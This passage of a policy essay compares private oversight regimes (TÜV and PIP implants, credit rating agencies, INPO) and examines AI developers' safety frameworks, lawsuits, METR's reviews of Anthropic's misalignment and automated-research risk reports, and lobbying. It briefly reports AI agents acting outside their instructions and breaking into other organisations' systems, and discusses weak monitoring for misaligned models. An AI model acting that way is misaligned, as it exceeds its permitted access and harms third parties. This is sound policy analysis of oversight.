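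TÜV Rheinland has a reasonable defence. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it says it was itself a victim of a sophisticated fraud, and the criminal courts agreed. It says its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It also argued in court that matching gel purchases to implants would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials for many products, and that auditors would do this only if they already suspected something. TÜV said that until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies'. If so, a regulator that judged certifiers by results would have had no reason to worry about TÜV before then.

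Courts have taken more than a decade to decide what a certifier owes people it has never dealt with. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. Between the 2013 and 2018 rulings, the European Union's Court of Justice set out the general rule, summarised in *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017). A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply with the rules, the body must do whatever is needed to find out.

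French judges then had to decide which signs TÜV should have noticed, and when. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable and accepted 13,456 women's claims (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected 6,205 others because the women's papers did not show that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each successful claimant, or about €40 million in all. Three months later the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

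In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the gap between gel purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But it overturned part of the Aix judgment, which had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the audit that should have exposed it took place in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, under which a certifier can be liable for not making unannounced inspections when the circumstances call for them.

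PIP remained liable for the harm throughout, but its victims could recover little from it once it was bankrupt, whereas TÜV had money to pay them. Under most plans for private oversight of AI, a lax overseer could lose its licence. Letting injured people sue it would add a second threat that doesn't depend on a government's willingness to act. The PIP litigation shows that such lawsuits can be slow and uncertain, since a certifier in 2004 could not have known what French courts would expect of it twenty years later.

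The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. The reform in the Gujarat audit trial also included surprise rechecks. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. They began as private publishers selling opinions to investors, and became overseers because American regulators wrote their ratings into financial rules. How much capital a bank or insurer had to hold depended on the ratings of its investments, and some funds could buy only highly rated debt. Since the 1970s, the companies issuing the debt have mostly chosen and paid the agencies.

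Before the financial crisis, much of the agencies' work was on structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages or other loans and sell slices of the pool, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, which made the highest ones look very safe. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that a fund that could not legally buy risky loans could buy a top-rated tranche of a pool made up entirely of them. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's, one of the three main agencies, downgraded 36,346 tranches. Nearly a third of them had held the top rating, AAA.

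An issuer could ask several agencies for their opinion and use only the most generous, a practice known as rating shopping. If this was common, tranches with a single rating should have been downgraded more often than the rest. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and age, those with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with agencies having downgraded 13% of tranches with one rating and 22% of those with three by January 2008, but this could be because issuers got more ratings for the more complicated products.

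For AAA tranches, one version of the calculation gives a gap of almost 14 points. Another gives a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. More than 80% of all tranches had two or three ratings, so this simple kind of shopping can explain only a small part of the collapse. An issuer might still have got lenient ratings from two agencies by threatening to drop one of them.

Benmelech and Dlugosz think a bigger cause was that the agencies' statistical models underestimated how often borrowers would default at the same time. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are unrelated, but 10% if the borrowers always default together, as they might if house prices fell. Banks built thousands of similar products, so the same mistake affected all of them.

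Honest mistakes and rating shopping can also make each other worse. A model used by Standard & Poor's assumed that companies in different industries defaulted independently, which made some products look safer than they did under other agencies' models. When the agency updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Only Standard & Poor's had rated 14 of those deals, so issuers seem to have chosen the agency with the most lenient model.

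There is also some direct evidence of favouritism. The economist Matthias Efing found that agencies gave better ratings to the structured products of issuers that brought them more business, after allowing for differences in risk. The pattern was strongest just before the crisis and for products backed by the worst loans.

Payment by issuers was not enough to cause all this, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, where rating shopping was rare. The main difference is probably that investors could judge ordinary bonds more easily themselves. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but doubts that ending payment by issuers would by itself make them accurate. AI evaluations are more like ratings of structured products than ratings of ordinary bonds, because few customers could check a safety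 certificate themselves.

The rules gave investors something like a safe harbour. A bank that held AAA debt met its capital requirement whether or not it had examined the underlying loans, so it had less reason to examine them. This is the ceiling on effort that critics of SB 813 feared, although it affected the product's buyers instead of its makers. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that money market funds could also hold debt rated slightly below AAA, yet banks made 70% to 85% of a typical product AAA. Many investors apparently relied on the top rating instead of investigating further, even when no rule told them to.

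Credit rating agencies had little to fear from lawsuits before 2008. Courts often treated ratings as constitutionally protected opinions, and a securities rule exempted the agencies from the liability other experts faced for statements in a prospectus. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the exemption and required regulators to remove ratings from their rules. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers include ratings in prospectuses, even though prospectuses for some securities had to include them. New sales of those securities began to stall, and the regulator dropped the requirement within days. AI evaluators could respond the same way to a law that made them liable, because they are few and a compulsory scheme could not work without them.

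### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Membership is voluntary, but Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO works alongside the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee training for plant staff.

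INPO resembles the kind of overseer that fails in that the utilities fund it and sit on its board. It differs in having no rival, so the utilities cannot switch to a more lenient overseer. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unusual because the industry oversees INPO while giving it authority to press individual members to change.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to how it involves chief executives. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and shares it with the rest of the industry but not the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of the others. Confidentiality may also make staff more willing to admit mistakes, though it prevents the public from checking whether the grades are fair.

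The grades affect insurance as well. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. It is a mutual, so the utilities own it and share its losses. An insurer in this position has the information and the motive, which cyber insurers lacked, to charge badly run plants more.

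Unlike INPO, the NRC can shut down a plant. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that management still had not changed, and the top executives soon left. INPO's peer pressure worked much better once the NRC had shown that it would close a plant.

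**Performance.** The average American reactor produced about 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

These figures measure reliability better than they measure safety. A plant that runs smoothly is probably safer, but it could also run smoothly because its managers put off repairs. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel down to its thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion while the plant was running.

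The lack of meltdowns since 1980 makes a very high risk unlikely, but it cannot show whether INPO reduced the annual risk per reactor from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. About 100 reactors have operated for 46 years, or about 4,600 reactor-years in total. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of melting down every year, there would still be about a 40% chance of having seen no meltdown.

The improvement may also have other causes. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Output rose much faster in the 1990s than in INPO's first decade. During the 1990s, some of the worst plants were closing and electricity markets were beginning to reward owners for every extra hour of operation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. INPO probably helped, but nobody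 can say how much because every plant joined, leaving none for comparison.

### The Price-Anderson cap

The owners of nuclear plants made these efforts under a ceiling on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, limits what the industry can owe to people harmed by an accident. Each owner now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion, the most they can owe. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times that amount.

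Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that the act explains INPO. Every owner may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so the owners insure one another and want to inspect one another. This resembles Ball's group revocation rule, under which other developers would lose their protection if one failed. The argument is weaker for 1979, when the contribution was only $5 million per reactor. The owners had much more to lose if another accident turned the public against nuclear power and closed all their plants.

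An accident also costs the plant's owner a great deal. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while insurers paid roughly $70 million in connection with other people's claims. So plant owners, like Larch in the first example, have a strong reason to keep spending on safety even when their liability is limited. The cap makes almost no difference to their incentives for an accident like Three Mile Island, but it would relieve them of most of the cost of harm to others in one like Fukushima.

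Nuclear power is a counterexample to the claim that limiting companies' liability must also limit their safety effort. Operators kept up their effort because much of INPO's advice pays for itself. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer whose model helped someone make a weapon might lose little itself, and precautions against that kind of misuse may never earn it any money.

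New companies are a test of how far INPO's influence depends on its members' circumstances. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies, and several start-ups said they might join later. The NRC also planned to inspect plants less often, which Nieh justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on fear of a public regulator, cutting inspections could weaken the private oversight that was supposed to replace them.

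### The four cases compared

| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants | Rating agencies | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated job | Deciding whether designs met FAA rules | Certifying devices and quality systems | Measuring risk for financial rules | Inspecting and grading plants; overseeing training |
| Who chose the overseer | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | PIP | Issuers | No choice: there is only one |
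| Who paid | Boeing | PIP | Issuers | All the utilities together |
| Company's liability | Left in place | Left in place, but PIP went bankrupt | Left in place for issuers; ratings helped investors satisfy regulators | Capped |
| Overseer's exposure | Engineers feared for their careers if they spoke up | Lawsuits, years later | Very little before 2008 | Members share the cost of a failure |
| Result | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Almost a million implants sold | Mass downgrades in 2007 and 2008 | High reliability, no further meltdown |
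| Main change | More disclosure and protection for company engineers | Unannounced visits | Ratings removed from many rules | Inspections may be cut |

In each of the three failures, the company chose and paid whoever checked it. The companies INPO inspects also fund it, so the more important difference may be that a utility cannot replace INPO with someone more lenient. This supports giving AI developers a single overseer, or having someone else choose their overseer. But a single overseer needs other reasons to stay strict. INPO had two: an accident at one plant would hurt all its members, and the NRC could close a plant.

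None of the failures is a clean test of a safe harbour, because certification never freed Boeing or PIP from liability for the harm they caused. The failures are evidence against relying on a weak overseer and against assuming that liability will make up for weak oversight. If certification had given Boeing immunity, its engineers would have faced the same pressures and the victims' families would have had no one to sue.

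Well-known failures are a biased sample. Suppose private overseers supervise 90 industries and public agencies supervise 10, and one industry in ten has a disaster under either system. A list of disasters would contain nine private failures and one public one, even though both systems are equally safe. The FAA's system of delegation also had long successful periods. American airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers' own staff did most of the certification work.

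INPO's fame creates a bias in the other direction, because people who favour private oversight tend to cite the best example. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling. According to Claims Journal (2010), the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Researchers would need to find the industries that tried to copy INPO's model, including those whose attempts have been forgotten, to learn how often it works.

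## How AI developers have behaved under current rules

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but at least one developer already does more than it requires. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published long reports on its risks and let outsiders criticise them, so its faults are easier to find than those of companies that disclose less.

### Published frameworks and the legal minimum

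Like SB 53, the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can sign a code of practice to help show that it meets those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| Matter | SB 53 | EU code of practice | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
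| Framework | Publish and follow one | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Anthropic has a legal framework and a separate voluntary policy |
| Risk reports | Publish summaries for new models | Send a full report on each model to the AI Office | Anthropic publishes long reports on its risks |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment |
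| Stopping | No rule | Go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable | Anthropic dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own |

Anthropic goes furthest beyond the minimum in its reporting. A summary would have satisfied SB 53, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, runs to 186 pages. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights Anthropic's admissions that it had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that much of this disclosure was voluntary.

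Van der Merwe and colleagues feared that negligence law would discourage companies from recording problems that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them. Anthropic had no protection from lawsuits, but it recorded and published one such problem, an eleven-month gap that had gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The third version, from early 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic also wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls this document weaker and says it contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's complaints and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended both changes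 as necessary for flexibility.

Having two documents is a predictable response to SB 53, because a cautious lawyer will keep ambitious promises out of the one the state can enforce. Anthropic's staff may work as they did before. But if Calvin is right, the state can enforce only the weaker document, and Anthropic can rewrite the other at any time.

In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI loosened a promise by saying it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A developer that fears falling behind has a reason to reduce its safety effort regardless of liability. So if a developer's effort falls after it gains legal protection, the protection may not be the cause.

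People disagree about whether any developer has fallen below SB 53's minimum. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A weakness of letting developers write their own rules is that they can also interpret any unclear wording.

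Developers took some of their costliest steps after accidents. After AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve safety. SB 53 does not require this. The companies had their reputations to protect, and perhaps lawsuits to avoid, since some of the agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

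### Safeguards for minors after lawsuits

The best evidence that lawsuits change developers' behaviour comes from how developers treat teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors the same day. Two Texas families also sued it that December, and a few days later it announced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

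| Date in 2025 | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| August 25 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about harm to children | – |
| August 26 | The Raines sue OpenAI, with wide press coverage | OpenAI admits its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
| September 2 | – | OpenAI says the controls will arrive within a month |
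| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies, including both of these | – |
| September 16 | Parents testify in the Senate; more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts SB 243, on companion chatbots | – |
| October 28 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | – |
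| October 29 | – | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. The federal inquiry and the Senate hearing came later, so they cannot explain the promise, though they may explain why OpenAI kept it so quickly and then added age estimation. The attorneys general had written only a day before the promise. The effect of the lawsuit is harder to separate from that of the press coverage, which was about the lawsuit. OpenAI had also already begun some related work, adding reminders in early August for users to take breaks.

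The evidence that lawsuits drove the change is weaker for Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats. A year had passed since Garcia sued, and the first lawsuits had produced much milder changes. The ban came one day after the Senate bill, and the company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The company's explanation is not conclusive, because a company defending itself in court has good reason not to name the lawsuits as its motive. But the bill might have forced the same change, and it was probably at least as important as the lawsuits. The lawsuits also added to the other pressures, since Garcia and Adam Raine's father were among the parents who testified in the Senate.

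 The lawsuits also fed the other pressures, since Garcia and Adam Raine's father were among the parents who testified in the Senate.

These safeguards went beyond what the law then required, and both companies adopted them while families could sue. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have blocked most claims like these. The press, regulators and legislators would still have applied pressure, but with less evidence, because lawsuits make chat logs and internal documents public.

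Nobody has shown how much safer the new measures made teenagers. A 15-year-old can lie about their age or open an account their parents don't know about. Companies can also easily cite parental controls as a precaution, as hospitals could with encryption. And these cases had a known victim and a written record of the conversations, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might never have such a record.

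### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but a good review gives Anthropic no defence in court. The reviews began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published to practise for duties its own policy might later impose. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

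METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and by August it had raised its rating of the risk to "low". The review may have contributed to that change, though Anthropic's models had also improved by then.

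In October METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

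Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

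A certificate would have left out most of this. If the reviewers had only had to decide whether the risk was low, Anthropic would have passed. Based on that review, a safe harbour could then have protected it from lawsuits, despite the reviewers' doubts about its safeguards and methods. The protection would also have lasted as the models became more capable, even though greater capability would have removed the reviewers' main reason for agreeing that the risk was low.

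Anthropic had no legal duty to respond to the review. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), five days before the review came out, that it was giving METR staff much wider access. Amodei had promised this in September, so the published review did not prompt the change. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but can require them to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

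The first results appeared on November 5. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

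The public statement was accurate but misled readers about the distance from the threshold. An outsider who had read both versions noticed this, but the statement would not have violated a law that only required Anthropic to follow its own framework.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its wider assessment. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, even though it had a veto then, but it removed a great deal from the November assessment without one, probably because the evaluators had seen much more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

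Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are fair objections to treating METR as a substitute for a regulator, but they are less persuasive against its findings, which were often unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic's control over access is the bigger problem, because an evaluator that can lose access has a reason to avoid harsh reports even if it takes no fee.

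### What developers lobby for

Developers' positions on bills give some idea of what they value. OpenAI supported the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI later supported SB 315, which requires outside audits and offers no such shield.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it takes the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe seriously, since protection from them would otherwise be worth little. This matters because, in Shavell's model, removing liability reduces effort only if liability was already affecting it. The evidence is weak, though, because supporting a bill takes a large company little money or work.

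A company can also want a shield without planning to cut its safety work. In the first example, Larch's expected cost is $60 million when it is liable and spends $30 million on safety. A certificate would reduce that cost to $42 million even if Larch kept its safety spending the same. Cutting that spending to $20 million would save only another $2 million. Larch would lobby hard for the certificate, and nine tenths of its gain would come from no longer paying for harm to other people.

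OpenAI's support for SB 315 shows that a developer may accept outside audits without receiving legal protection in return, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee had hoped. But OpenAI may simply have supported the bill because it expected the bill to pass or preferred it to a stricter one.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is harder to reconcile with its public position. In June 2026, the company proposed that Congress require safety tests, independent evaluation and penalties tied to global revenue (Quartz, 2026). It also urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them (The American Bazaar, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

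Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

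Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim thinks the draft is better on security, models escaping containment and automated AI research.

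The draft would have preempted SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, while leaving child safety laws in place. It would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim mentions no immunity from claims for damages, so an injured person could apparently still have sued, unless a court read the preemption clause more broadly. The draft was therefore mainly a ceiling on the states, and a rigid one because only Congress could have raised the federal standard.

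Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared its draft bill with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as legislation. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After criticism from safety advocates, Cimino said the preemption language was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it.

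Hashim thinks Anthropic was acting on its business interests. Mowshowitz thinks the company was more afraid that the government would use the rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and it would explain the strict limits on blocking a model. It does not explain letting evaluators certify themselves, since licensing by an independent body would protect Anthropic from a hostile official about as well.

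A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal. Anthropic is presumably more favourable to it, since evaluators already work inside the company and it would have less to change. Its support could be sincere even if the rule would cost its competitors more. The leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill would probably have preempted a Massachusetts law of this kind.

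### No developer has had the protection yet

As of early December 2026, no AI developer had worked under a law that blocks injury suits over certified models. Connecticut's pilot programme comes closest, though it gives developers only some help in court.

Every company described here could therefore be sued when it decided what to publish, whom to let in and which safeguards to add. Amodei lists support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards and a delayed model release among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety, and Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly. With legal protection, Anthropic might have done fewer of these things, or it might still have done them all, since Amodei says its strategy is to raise standards across the industry by example.

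Connecticut could provide a first test if researchers record what developers do before they join the pilot and what they stop doing afterwards. Researchers should look especially at work that verification does not require, such as publishing embarrassing findings or giving outsiders wider access. But as with Ohio's cybersecurity law, protection in one state may barely affect a national company's budget.
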